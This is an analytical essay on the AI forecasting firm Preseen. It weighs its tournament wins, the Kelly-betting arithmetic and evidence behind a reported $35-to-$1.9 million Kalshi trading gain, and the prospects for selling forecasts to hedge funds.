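Preseen's best result against people came in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on finance. Its bot won in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of every human entrant, including MarcosO, who did well in both the spring Cup and the early part of the summer Cup. Agarwal says this was the first time a bot had beaten a field of people to win a Metaculus tournament. No bot had placed higher than third in the Cup by the end of spring, which is consistent with that claim.

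Agarwal writes that the bot won "by a wide margin," but he gives no scores and no number of entrants, so it's impossible to say how much of the win could be luck. A lead of 500 points would be strong evidence of skill, but a lead of 40 would mean little. Beating fifty committed people is also much harder than beating ten, and we know only that at least one entrant, MarcosO, was strong.

His selection of results also favors the company. He lists the bot tournament win, third place in the spring Cup and the Market Pulse win. He doesn't mention the summer Cup, which was still running when he published his essay at the end of July. About four weeks earlier, Alexander had reported that Chestnut was 40th in it.

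Market Pulse is more work for bot makers than the Cup. Metaculus tells them that their bots have to handle groups of numeric questions and update continuously while the questions are open. On a numeric question, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible values, and a group might cover the closing prices of several shares. Bots can win prizes in Market Pulse but not in the Cup, which gives their makers more reason to enter. Metaculus lists the prize pool as $7,500.

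These rules give software an advantage that has little to do with understanding markets. Suppose that a question asks where a share index will close on Friday, and that the index typically moves 1% a day in a direction nobody can predict. Over the weekend before, with five trading days to go, a sensible forecast has a typical error of about 2.2%:

√5 × 1% ≈ 2.2%

By Thursday evening only one day is left, so a bot can center its forecast on Thursday's close and narrow the typical error to 1%. A person who hasn't updated their forecast since the weekend still has a range more than twice as wide, centered on an old price. On average (using logarithms, as the peer score does), the bot assigns about 2.2 times as much probability to values near the actual close. The bot scores much better that day without predicting the market's direction.

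A careful person could make the same update to one question in a minute, but many people will miss some days if they have to move dozens of ranges every evening for three months. The bot that wins Market Pulse may therefore be the one that most reliably copies current prices and gets the size of normal movements right. These skills are useful, but neither would make money in a market where everyone else can see the same prices.

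### Whether bots are better at finance

In July, Alexander said that if forced to guess, he would call bots "very slightly better in finance" and people very slightly better in everything else. He suggested that AI may have a special advantage in finance because the field is self-contained and full of data, but he called this the most speculative of his explanations for bots' trading profits.

The reason is sensible, but Market Pulse is weak evidence for it. The tournament differs from the Cup in its subject, its numeric format and how much updating it demands, and any of these could explain the win. In the spring bot tournament, the bot team beat the Pros on numeric questions but lost to them on yes-or-no questions. Those samples were small, and numeric questions aren't all about finance, but the result suggests the format may matter as much as the subject.

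If diligence is AI's main advantage, as de Neufville believes, bots might instead gain the most on obscure questions outside finance. Traders with a lot of money have studied most financial questions, and prices already reflect their conclusions. That should leave less for a diligent bot to discover than on a question about Ethiopian election results, where the answer may be in a document that almost nobody has read.

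The second half of Alexander's guess has held up less well. When he made it, people had taken the top two places in the spring Cup, whose questions cover many subjects. Seven weeks later, a bot led the summer Cup and bots held half of the top ten. In November, he wrote that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and he no longer made an exception for subjects outside finance.

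A fair test would give the same people and bots yes-or-no questions about finance and other subjects, with the same deadlines, and score each question at a single moment. If the bots' lead was larger on the financial questions, Alexander would be right that the subject itself makes a difference. The test would need several hundred questions of each kind, because a "very slight" advantage would be indistinguishable from chance in a season as short as the Cup's.

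## The Kalshi account that grew from $35 to $1.9 million

Tournament forecasters compete with each other, while a trader on Kalshi competes with the market price, which already reflects the opinions of people who have bet money. Summer reportedly beat that price by enough to turn $35 into about $1.9 million. This is the most striking claim about Preseen, but it has much less evidence behind it than the tournament results.

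### Two versions of the story

Alexander published the first version of the story on July 2, 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wrote that a startup founder had told him the startup's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Later in the article, he identified the company as Preseen and said it claimed to have multiplied its money 100,000 times. That multiple is too high, since $2 million is about 57,000 times $35.

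Four weeks later, Agarwal put the total at "roughly $1.9 million," also over seven months. He named Summer as the trader and wrote that the trading happened before Preseen was a company. The two totals are close, so Alexander or the founder probably rounded up.

The versions differ more on who did the trading. Alexander credits the founder's AI, while Agarwal says only that Summer made the money. The software may have chosen and placed every trade, or Summer may have read its forecasts and decided which to bet on. Preseen's customers would want to know which happened, because they are buying the software without Summer's judgment.

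Both versions seem to come from Summer. Alexander writes that he believes the founder but doesn't mention seeing any records. Agarwal may have seen some before he invested. He writes that the founders "published the receipts," which is fair for the tournaments, where Metaculus keeps the scores. But he cites no account statement or list of trades for the Kalshi profit.

Neither writer says which seven months these were. Alexander seems to have met the founder in June 2026, so they must have started by about November 2025. If Summer traded with the tool he rebuilt in 2025, they can't have started before that year. The dates matter because Kalshi's trading volume grew so much in this period. Asplund's *Kurush Dubash, CEO of Dome, on unified API for prediction markets* puts it at about $17 billion for all of 2025. Gouker's *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*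 (2026) puts it at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about 33 times as much per day.

Alexander and Agarwal also leave out which markets Summer traded, how many trades he made, how large his worst losses were and whether he added money. The phrase "turned $35 into" suggests he added none. But if he had deposited another $5,000 in the second month, the final balance would be almost as impressive, while the multiple of $35 would mean little.

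The $35 probably doesn't include the cost of the AI either. FutureSearch's published system for Kalshi markets costs about 60 cents a question. Five hundred forecasts at that price would cost $300, more than eight times the opening balance.

### What a 54,000-fold gain requires

Going from $35 to $1.9 million multiplies the money about 54,000 times. That takes 15.7 doublings, or one about every two weeks for seven months. At a steady rate, the account would have grown 4.75-fold each month:

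| End of month | Account balance | Profit that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $170 | $130 |
| 2 | $790 | $620 |
| 3 | $3,700 | $3,000 |
| 4 | $18,000 | $14,000 |
| 5 | $84,000 | $67,000 |
| 6 | $400,000 | $316,000 |
| 7 | $1,900,000 | $1,500,000 |

The real account can't have grown this smoothly. It probably grew faster than this at first and more slowly later, because small bets are easier to place. Still, the table shows how the small opening balance inflates the multiple. The first three months account for more than 40% of the growth, measured in doublings, but less than $4,000 of the profit. A trader who had started with $3,700 and made the same $1.9 million would have multiplied the money only about 500 times.

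### From a probability to a bet

Suppose Summer's software gives an event a 60% chance and Kalshi sells the contract for 50 cents. If the software is right, each contract will earn 10 cents on average. The trader also has to decide how much of the account to stake. If he stakes everything each time, he will soon lose it all.

The usual answer comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who published it in 1956. Kelly looked for the stake that makes an account grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a contract with price c and an event with probability p, that stake is this share of the account:

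Kelly stake = (p − c)/(1 − c)

With p = 0.60 and c = 0.50, the Kelly stake is 20%. A trader with $100 would spend $20 on 40 contracts. If the event happens, the contracts pay $40 and the account rises to $120. If it doesn't, the account falls to $80. The average growth, measured in natural logarithms so that gains and losses compound correctly, is about 0.020 per bet:

0.60 × ln 1.20 + 0.40 × ln 0.80 ≈ 0.020

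A 54,000-fold gain is 10.9 in natural logarithms, so it would typically take about 540 bets like this, one after another.

Doubling the stake to 40% would double the average profit on each bet, but the account would typically shrink. Each win would multiply it by 1.4 and each loss by 0.6, and over many bets the losses would slightly outweigh the wins, so even a trader with an edge can go broke.

The value of a 10-point edge depends on the contract's price. If a contract costs 5 cents and the event has a 10% chance, the edge is only 5 points, but the Kelly trader's account grows by about 0.021 per bet, slightly more than in the first example. The stake is also smaller, at 5.3% of the account. A bot that can reliably distinguish 5% events from 10% events could therefore earn as much as one that finds larger errors in the middle of the range.

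### How much a better score is worth

In the example, a win multiplied the account by 1.2, which is 0.60/0.50, and a loss multiplied it by 0.8, which is 0.40/0.50. This holds for every Kelly bet. The account is always multiplied by the trader's probability for what happened, divided by the market's probability for it. In logarithms:

Growth = ln(trader's probability) − ln(market's probability)

This is Metaculus' head-to-head score without the factor of 100. So a Kelly trader's profit is their score against the market price, converted into money. If p is right, the average growth is the average lead in log score, which is 2.0 points per question in the example. Turning $35 into $1.9 million takes a total lead of about 1,090 points.

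Small differences in tournament scores would therefore be worth a lot of money. In spring 2026, the Pros led the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question on 99 questions. If the bots' forecasts had been market prices and the Pros had bet against them one question at a time, without fees, the Pros would have multiplied their money about 3.4 times.

Preseen-Atlas averaged 18 points in the same tournament. If market prices were as inaccurate as the average bot's forecasts, it could have made the whole Kalshi gain in about 60 bets, but real prices are usually much more accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically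 biased in some highly consequential areas.

A trader could profit from such biases. Even well-calibrated prices can be wrong about particular events, and a trader who can identify those events can also make money.

### Fees, spreads and overconfidence

The 540-bet example leaves out costs. Kalshi earned $263.5 million in fees in 2025, according to a Yahoo Finance calculation cited by the trade publication SGI Europe. On the year's $17 billion in volume, that averages about 1.5 cents per contract, if each contract counts as $1 of volume. Fees on individual trades could be higher or lower, and Kalshi may charge differently now.

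A trader in a hurry also pays part of the spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept. If buyers offer 49 cents and sellers ask 51, the midpoint implies a probability of about 50%, but a contract costs 51 cents, or 52.5 cents with the average fee.

At that price, the Kelly stake falls from 20% to 15.8% and average growth from 0.020 to 0.011. On a contract that pays $1, costs of 2.5 cents remove a quarter of the 10-point edge and more than 40% of the growth.

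Overconfidence is worse. Suppose the trader believes an event has a 60% chance when it really has 55%. He is still more accurate than the market, but he stakes 20% of his account, about twice what he should. Even without fees, his account stops growing. With fees and the spread, it shrinks by an average of 0.4% per bet.

| True chance | Trader's estimate | Cost of contract | Stake | Average growth per bet | Bets for a 54,000-fold gain |
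|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50¢ | 20% | 0.020 | 540 |
| 60% | 60% | 50¢ | 10% (half the Kelly stake) | 0.015 | 720 |
| 60% | 60% | 52.5¢ | 15.8% | 0.011 | 960 |
| 55% | 60% | 50¢ | 20% | about 0 | No typical gain |
| 55% | 60% | 52.5¢ | 15.8% | −0.004 | Typical loss |

Many traders protect themselves by staking half of what the formula recommends. In the example, this reduces growth by only a quarter, and the account would still grow if the true chance were 55% and there were no fees.

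If Summer's account grew as reported, his forecasts can't have been badly overconfident, unless he kept his stakes small or was very lucky. Calibration matters more to a trader than to a tournament entrant because a trader's losses leave less money for later trades.

### How quickly the money had to come back

A trader can't stake money that is still in open contracts. If Summer had made 540 bets one after another in seven months, each would have had to finish in about nine and a half hours. He could have held many contracts at once, but only by putting part of the account into each.

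In the most favorable case, he divides the whole account among so many unrelated contracts that luck cancels out. If each contract costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1, the account grows 20% each time they all settle. With weekly settlement, $35 becomes about $8,300 after thirty weeks. Reaching $1.9 million in that time takes sixty rounds, so the contracts would have to settle about every three and a half days. If they cost 52.5 cents each, they would have to settle about every two and a half days.

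Summer therefore probably traded contracts that settled within days, sold many of them early, or found errors much larger than 10 points. Selling early makes money when the price moves toward the trader's estimate. A contract bought at 50 cents and sold at 60 earns 20% before costs, and the trader doesn't have to wait for the event.

Large pricing errors are possible too. Alexander complains that prediction market traders exploit rules that don't match the common-sense meaning of a question. Software that reads every rule could find contracts that most people have misunderstood. If a contract is priced at 50% and the true chance is 80%, the account earns 60% per round and needs only about 23 rounds, or one every nine days.

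Contracts that settle quickly are easy to find on Kalshi because most of its business is sports, which made up 89% of its 2025 fees by Yahoo Finance's calculation. If Summer made most of his money on games or other daily events, his profit would be weak evidence that Preseen can forecast the kind of events it sells forecasts on, such as elections, wars or treaties. Profit from economic data and politics would be much better evidence. Apart from the trades themselves, a breakdown of his profit by type of event is the most useful thing he could disclose.

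### Why a large account is harder to grow

Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can use before its own trades remove the profit. The account needed $35 of profit to double the first time and $950,000 to double the last time.

Suppose sellers in a market offer 1,000 contracts at 50 cents, another 1,000 at 51, and so on up to 59. A trader who correctly thinks the event has a 60% chance earns an average of 10 cents on each of the first thousand contracts, 9 cents on each of the second thousand, and so on down to 1 cent on each of the last thousand. If he buys all 10,000, he spends $5,450 and earns an average of $550 before fees. A trader with a million dollars can't expect to earn more, because buying above 60 cents loses money on average.

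Such a market is practically unlimited for a $35 account. The Kelly stake is $7, which buys 14 contracts without moving the price. For a $950,000 account, the Kelly stake is $190,000, or 380,000 contracts at 50 cents. The trader would have to find about 1,700 markets like this one to double the account to $1.9 million.

Alexander similarly writes that a person who finds a mispriced market can put in only "a few thousand dollars" before the price corrects. He says people may spend hours finding and analyzing one such market, whereas AI can bet on hundreds every week. At 300 a week, betting on 1,700 markets would take almost six weeks. Unless Summer found bigger markets, the last doubling probably took longer than the two-week average.

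Kalshi as a whole had enough trading for the last doubling of Summer's account. If every contract he bought during that doubling cost 50 cents and had a 10-point edge, he would have needed 9.5 million of them. Traders exchanged about 650 million contracts in an average two weeks of 2025. But if trading was split between sports and other subjects in the same way as fees, only about 70 million of those were outside sports. Summer would have needed roughly an eighth of them, and would very likely have moved prices against himself. For 2025, at least, this is another reason to suspect that sports or a few very large markets played some part.

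There is far more room now. Gouker counts about $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume as parlays, which pay only if several things all happen. That leaves $74 billion in other trading. Non-sports trading may still be a small part of it. SGI Europe put sports at 85% of Kalshi's volume in one week of June 2026, after adding the Exotics category, which Kalshi's chief executive had left out. Even 15% of the current volume would be more than ten times the non-sports trading of 2025.

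### Whether he could do it again

Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat the gain over the next seven months, which Alexander calculated would bring him to $200 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs had begun to compete for what was left.

The answer makes the original claim more believable, since someone trying to impress would have had reason to promise more. It is also consistent with the arithmetic. Even with the correct multiple, repeating the growth would bring the account to about $103 billion, six times the total traded on Kalshi in 2025.

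His competitors are probably a small group with a lot of money. According to Asplund, 0.5% of traders account for 80% of prediction market trading. They include wealthy individuals, small hedge funds and algorithmic trading firms of one or two people. Summer traded alone before he had a company, so he presumably belonged to the last category.

Commenters on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagree about whether such competition will eliminate the profits. One expects price errors to disappear instantly once everyone trades with a similar superforecaster. Another replies that new information arrives every second, so new errors will keep appearing, and AI will correct them before a person can react. The second commenter compares this to stock markets, where high-speed traders already do the same.

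The second reader is probably closer to the truth, but that may not help Preseen, whose product takes about fifteen minutes to answer a question. If competitors correct prices within seconds of the news, Preseen would have to look for errors that take research to find, such as those that come from misreading a rule or missing a document in Amharic. Alexander expects that if AI keeps improving, bots will compete with each other for the money of careless sports fans.

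### Luck and selection

Most prediction market traders don't make money. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reports that more than 70% of Kalshi traders lost money over six months, while one 26-year-old says he makes six figures a month. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis that found that more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on those elections lost money. Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, so large gains for a few traders require losses by many others.

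With so many traders, someone will get rich by luck. If prices are fair and there are no fees, a group of unskilled traders who start with $35 each will still average $35 at the end, however they bet. At most one in 54,000 of them can therefore finish with $1.9 million, because more winners than that would raise the average above $35 even if everyone else lost everything.

The account's growth is weaker evidence against luck than it sounds. If a million unskilled traders had tried for a gain this large, up to 18 could have made it. The easiest way is to stake everything on sixteen even bets in a row and win them all. Very few people trade like that, so the real number of lucky winners is probably much lower. But we would hear about those winners and almost never about the traders who lost their $35.

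The number of trades would help separate luck from skill. If Summer made most of the money on sixteen huge bets, luck is a reasonable explanation. If he made it on 540 even-money bets, each 20% of his balance, he must have won about 60% of them, which an unskilled trader would do less than once in 500,000 tries. A record of several thousand small trades would be even stronger evidence of skill.

The tournament results also make pure luck unlikely, since we wouldn't expect a trader who had only been lucky on Kalshi to build bots that finish at or near the top of forecasting tournaments. Summer, or at least his software, almost certainly had some skill at this.

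But a skilled trader can also be lucky. In the 540-bet example, the trader has a real 10-point edge on every bet and stakes exactly the right amount, yet about a third of such traders would finish with either less than $18,000 or more than $190 million. Kalshi's markets couldn't absorb the bets needed to reach the upper figure, but the lower one is realistic, so someone just as skilled as Summer could easily have made a hundredth as much.

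Selection matters here too, because the trader who becomes famous is the one who succeeded. Suppose six people had AI traders good enough to make $18,000 in a typical seven months, with swings as large as those in the example. Each would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching $1.9 million, so the chance that at least one did would be about 65%. The most likely explanation for Summer's profit is that he had a good system, was early to a market with weak competition, and was luckier than most people with such a system would have been.

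### Beating the price on some questions

*The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants did worse than the market price when scored on all of the benchmark's questions. That is compatible with an AI making $1.9 million by betting against prices, since a trader can skip any market where he has no advantage.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 contracts that each cost 50 cents. On 80 of them the price is exactly right, but the forecaster mistakenly says 40% or 60%. On the other 20 it has found something the market missed, and correctly says 60%. It loses about 2 points to the price on each of the 80 and gains about 2 on each of the 20. On average it trails the price by 1.2 points per question, so it would be one of the 442.

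If the same forecaster bet on only those 20 contracts, one at a time, with Kelly stakes and no fees, it would typically gain about 50%. If it bet on all 100, it would typically lose about 70% of its money.

The forecaster therefore has to identify when its forecast is more accurate than the market price. Its largest disagreements with the price may also be its worst mistakes, so the simplest rule, betting wherever it disagrees most, could lose money. If a bot forecasts 90% and the market price implies 30%, the bot may have found a new document or misread the rules. A supervisor agent like the AIA Forecaster's could run extra searches to find out which. Neither Alexander nor Agarwal says how Summer chose his trades.

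A trader can also choose markets that few capable people have studied. The Forecasting Research Institute takes ForecastBench's market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, but not from Kalshi. The failure of 442 entrants to match those prices therefore doesn't directly show how hard Kalshi's prices were to beat. The founder's remark about easy money suggests that many Kalshi prices weren't very hard to beat at the time.

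### Accuracy without profit

FutureSearch both forecasts and trades, so it is better placed than most companies to compare the two. Someone at the company told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built so that its profit doesn't depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. He also reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander believed him but noted that the stock market result could be luck.

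Yet Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, argues that forecasting skill doesn't automatically produce trading profit. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he also discusses why a real forecasting edge can remain invisible.

A forecaster can be more accurate than the market price on Kalshi and still lose money after trading costs. Suppose the market gives an event a 50% chance and a forecaster correctly gives it 52%. Over enough such questions, the forecaster would outscore the market price in a tournament. But if the contract costs 52.5 cents after the fee and spread, a trader who buys it loses half a cent on average.

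A correct forecast can also be a poor trade if the contract takes too long to settle. If a contract costs 90 cents and the event has a 95% chance of happening, the buyer earns an average of 5.6% before fees. That return is excellent if the contract settles tomorrow, but over two years it comes to less than 3% a year, and a trader whose account is doubling every two weeks would not tie up money for that.

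The second point is largely a matter of sample size. A trader with a 10-point edge on 50-cent contracts wins 60% of the time, and after 100 independent bets that win rate is two standard errors above chance. With a 2-point edge, it takes 2,500 bets to get that far. A fund with the smaller edge that makes ten such bets a week would need almost five years to distinguish its profits from luck by the same standard, and by then its software and its competitors would have changed.

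A full list of Summer's trades would avoid much of this problem. For each trade, an outsider could compare the price he paid with the price an hour or a day later, well before the event. If the market repeatedly moved toward his estimates after he bought, and didn't later move back, that would show he knew something before other traders did, and it would be much harder to explain as luck than a final balance.

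## Selling forecasts to hedge funds

A hedge fund could earn far more from Preseen's forecasts than Summer could on Kalshi, because it has more money and trades in larger markets. According to Agarwal, by July 2026 Preseen was running pilots with several very large hedge funds, an international financial data and media company, and a big alternative asset manager (a firm that invests in things like private companies, private loans and property).

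Agarwal doesn't name any of the firms. A pilot is a trial and may be free, so the list shows that large firms are curious about Preseen, but not that they will pay for it. He also writes that demand is growing faster than a company of two founders can handle, but he gives no revenue figures or prices.

The closest comparisons for Preseen's price are the costs of alternatives. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8. Alexander says a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A fund would probably buy a subscription rather than single forecasts, so Preseen's price could be far from either figure.

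In a survey described in Hedgeweek's *AI in hedge fund investing*, every fund manager surveyed was using AI, experimenting with it or planning to adopt it. But "using AI" can mean summarizing documents, so the survey is weak evidence of demand for forecasts.

Preseen mostly promotes itself with its tournament results. De Neufville reproduces a quotation from Veselovsky that Metaculus used in August to publicize an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* on AI forecasting. It describes some of the world's best forecasters competing in a "World Cup of Forecasting." A hedge fund, however, has to beat the market price rather than other forecasters.

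### How a fund would use a forecast

Suppose a fund can buy an asset that will gain 3% if an event happens and lose 2% if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected return is:

3% × p − 2% × (1 − p) = 5% × p − 2%

The fund breaks even if p is 40%. If Preseen forecasts 55% and is right, the expected return is 0.75%.

On a $250 million position, that is about $1.9 million, as much as Summer's whole reported gain. The fund could lose $5 million on the trade, but it can make many other trades. Funds can often buy this much of a government bond or a major currency without moving the price much, whereas a small Kalshi market may have only a few thousand dollars' worth of mispriced contracts.

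The profit depends on the price being wrong. Say that the asset costs $100 and will be worth $103 if the event happens and $98 if it doesn't. If other investors come to agree with the 55% forecast, they will bid the price up until there is nothing left to earn:

| Price of the asset | Probability implied by the price | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected profit if the true chance is 55% |
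|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 40% | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.75 |
| $100.25 | 45% | $2.75 | $2.25 | $0.50 |
| $100.50 | 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| $100.75 | 55% | $2.25 | $2.75 | $0.00 |

The forecast also has to be more accurate than the one implied by the market price. If the true chance is 30%, a fund that trusts the 55% forecast and buys at $100 will lose 0.5% on average.

Even a perfect forecast of the event isn't enough if the fund misjudges how the asset will react. If the asset would rise by only 1% instead of 3% when the event happens, because of other news that day or because investors care less than expected, the expected return with a 55% chance of the event is −0.35%. Preseen supplies the 55%, but the fund still needs good estimates of the 3% gain if the event happens and the 2% loss if it doesn't.

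A short pilot can't show whether the forecasts make money. Suppose a fund makes twelve unrelated, equal-sized trades like this one. It will make a profit about 89% of the time if the true chance of winning each trade is 55%, but also about 56% of the time if the forecasts are worthless and the true chance is 40%. A fund would learn more by asking for several hundred forecasts and scoring them against market prices without trading on them.

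### Institutional trading on Kalshi

An event contract pays $1 or nothing depending on whether the event happens, so the fund doesn't have to guess how an asset will react. Andy Ross, who runs Kalshi's institutional business, argues that a fund that expects a particular candidate to win an election can bet on that directly instead of shorting stocks that may move for unrelated reasons.

Large investors seem to be arriving on Kalshi. In the *Fortune* article *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, Chernikova (2026) reports that institutions traded $26.3 billion there in October, up from $622.7 million in April. The number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822. Most of the increase came from each account trading more, as monthly volume per account grew about 16-fold, from $2 million to $32 million.

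The figures come from Kalshi, which has good reason to want a more serious reputation. According to Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, the exchange is trying to look less like a casino and is building a terminal to compete with Bloomberg's.

Much of the new trading probably has little to do with the events Preseen forecasts. Sports and combos (Kalshi's name for parlays) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while financial and economics contracts made up less than 1%. These percentages cover all traders, and institutions may favor finance more than the public does. But if institutions traded the same mix as everyone else, less than $263 million of their October total was in finance and economics. The $250 million position in the example would account for nearly all of that.

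The 30 days also included the US midterm elections, so politics probably had a larger share than usual, and sports a smaller one.

Chernikova's article cites an economist who says parlays appear to drive most of the growth. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, divides the institutions on prediction markets into three groups. Some make markets, buying and selling all day while trying to keep their positions balanced. Others quote prices for parlays and take the other side of gamblers' bets. The rest trade on single events and try to profit from small traders, who tend to pay too much for long shots.

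Parlays can produce a lot of volume from little gambling money. A parlay on five unrelated even-money events has about a 3% chance of paying out, so a fair price for a $1 payout is about 3 cents. The gambler puts up 3 cents and the institution puts up 97, but the trade counts as $1 of volume if Kalshi measures volume by face value. To do this well, an institution needs to know how the parts of a parlay are related and answer quickly, so a forecast that takes fifteen minutes would be little use to it. Zitzewitz's third group is a more plausible market for Preseen.

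Some buyers also want to hedge, or offset a risk they already have. In April, Fathom Energy, an environmental hedge fund, used a Kalshi contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. Greenlight Commodities, the broker that arranged the trade, has since handled others from $25,000 to $7 million, most between $100,000 and $250,000. It had about five active clients when *Fortune* spoke to it. Greenlight had first pitched prediction markets to its longtime power and gas clients, expecting them to try a small trade on natural gas storage data, but none did.

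John Conlon, a director at Greenlight, says every trade the firm has brokered was a genuine hedge. But the firm generally doesn't know what else its clients own, so it can't calculate how much the hedges saved them. Nearly all of October's $26.3 billion came from Kalshi's ordinary order book. Brokers like Greenlight negotiate their trades separately, so the known hedges are a tiny part of the total.

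Ross points out that the hedge funds that have joined Kalshi or are preparing to join manage more than $1 trillion together, but most of that money will never be traded on Kalshi. One of the firms he names, AQR, says it is exploring whether its own models are suited to trading on prediction markets. AQR could buy forecasts, but it sounds more like a competitor.

Other investors use prediction market prices without trading on those markets. Franklin Templeton, an asset manager, feeds prediction market data to an AI analyst it built. Before one Federal Reserve decision, Kalshi's prices differed by 10 percentage points from the probabilities that CME, a large futures exchange, had calculated. Both implied that the Fed would probably leave rates unchanged, and it did. One decision isn't enough to tell which source is more accurate, but a fund that trusted Kalshi's price could have used it to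 trade in the much larger futures market.

For a question like this, Preseen has to compete with a good forecast that is already public. It has a better chance on questions that no market covers. Alexander notes that prediction markets cover only a small selection of general-interest questions, while a fund may care about one regulator's decision on one company.

### Reasons and updates

De Neufville thinks that using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. A decision maker who gets only a probability doesn't know what to do with it. He argues that people also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely, and to compare many possible courses of action. Assembling human forecasters to do all this is often too slow and expensive, so he expects AI to make forecasting useful to many more people.

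A fund uses the reasons behind a forecast mainly to check whether it draws on information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose Preseen gives an event 55% while the price implies 40%. The fund should buy if the explanation cites a court filing that few investors have read, but not if it shows that the agents misread the question or relied on a poll everyone had already seen.

FutureSearch gives several paragraphs of reasoning with each of its Kalshi forecasts, including the main uncertainties and what could change the probability. It ranks the markets by how much its forecast differs from the price. Explanations are especially useful at the top of such a list, but they can leave out evidence the agent found, as happened with the Nigerian lecturers' strike.

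A fund needs updated forecasts to decide when to sell. If the forecast falls from 55% to 45% while the price stays at $100, the expected return drops from 0.75% to 0.25%, and the fund may have better uses for its money. Small changes are harder to interpret. If Preseen's forecasts move by 3 points between updates without any news, as the AIA Forecaster's probably would, the expected return on the $250 million position will seem to change by $375,000. A fund that traded on every such change would waste money on trading costs.

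### Forecasts that depend on another event

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts.

In an example from FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a user asks Claude when a US restriction will end if it was imposed because of a genuine risk of foreign access. Claude sends the question and the condition to FutureSearch's system, which returns two forecasts, one for each case. The difference between them is the condition's effect on the answer.

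A fund could use both numbers. Suppose the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and a crash has a 12% chance if they win and an 8% chance if they lose. The overall chance of a crash must then be 10%:

0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 8% = 10%

If the seller separately forecasts a 15% chance of a crash, at least one of its numbers is wrong. If the forecasts are consistent, the fund can prepare a trade for each election result. An interview with FutureSearch's chief executive in The Transcript Desk covers a more ambitious version, in which many linked forecasts would form a consistent model of the world.

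A small difference between the two cases may be noise. If each forecast typically varies by 3 points from run to run, the difference between them varies by about 4, which is as large as the election's supposed effect in this example.

Preseen's tournament results don't show how good its conditional forecasts are. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional question. Experts told Alexander that AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than the best superforecasters and would probably improve gradually. The institute expected to have a better measurement within a few months.

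Any seller will also take longer to build a track record on these conditional questions, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, about 100 of 500 forecasts will be scored.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Voters might elect Democrats in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and the economy might then stay bad in 2027. A forecaster would be right to expect a worse economy after a Democratic win, even if the win did no harm.

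This matters less to a hedge fund than to most buyers. If a Democratic win is a reliable sign of a weak economy, a fund can profit from the connection whatever the cause. A government choosing a policy or a company deciding whether to build a factory needs to know what its own decision would cause. Funds may therefore be easier for Preseen to satisfy than the wider group of decision makers de Neufville has in mind.

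A forecaster could estimate the effect of an election by holding other conditions constant, such as the state of the economy and whether the country is at war, and changing only the election result. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. An AI could forecast them all for about $600 if each forecast cost 60 cents, as FutureSearch's Kalshi forecasts did. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

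Such a study is difficult because researchers can't rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success in a game might not carry over to real economies, but the results could show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences at all.

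Alexander's third open question is whether AI can forecast AI progress. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts don't think these misses show a special problem. Investors will want forecasts about AI companies, and sellers already offer them. One of FutureSearch's sample requests is for the 2027 revenue of five AI labs. A good record on elections may not carry over to this subject.

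### When several clients buy the same forecast

If only one fund buys on Preseen's forecast, it may get the asset at $100, but if several do, the later ones might pay $100.50 and expect to earn only a third as much. The funds would also tend to sell together when the forecast fell, which could push the price down before most of them had sold.

Preseen's pilots may conflict. A hedge fund would like to be the only one with a forecast, while a data and media company would probably want to show it to thousands of subscribers. Preseen could sell each fund exclusive answers to its own questions and sell general forecasts more widely, but two funds that ask similar questions would still get similar answers.

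Some of Preseen's forecasts are already on public web pages, such as one on the 2026 Senate election in Michigan that de Neufville links to. These pages are good advertising and let outsiders check the forecasts later, but a fund has little reason to pay for forecasts its competitors can read for free.

### Whether the seller also trades

A company that sells forecasts could buy the asset before its client does. If its purchases raise the price from $100 to $100.25, the client loses a third of the expected profit. The client's questions are also valuable to the seller, because a fund that asks whether regulators will block a certain merger reveals what it may be about to buy.

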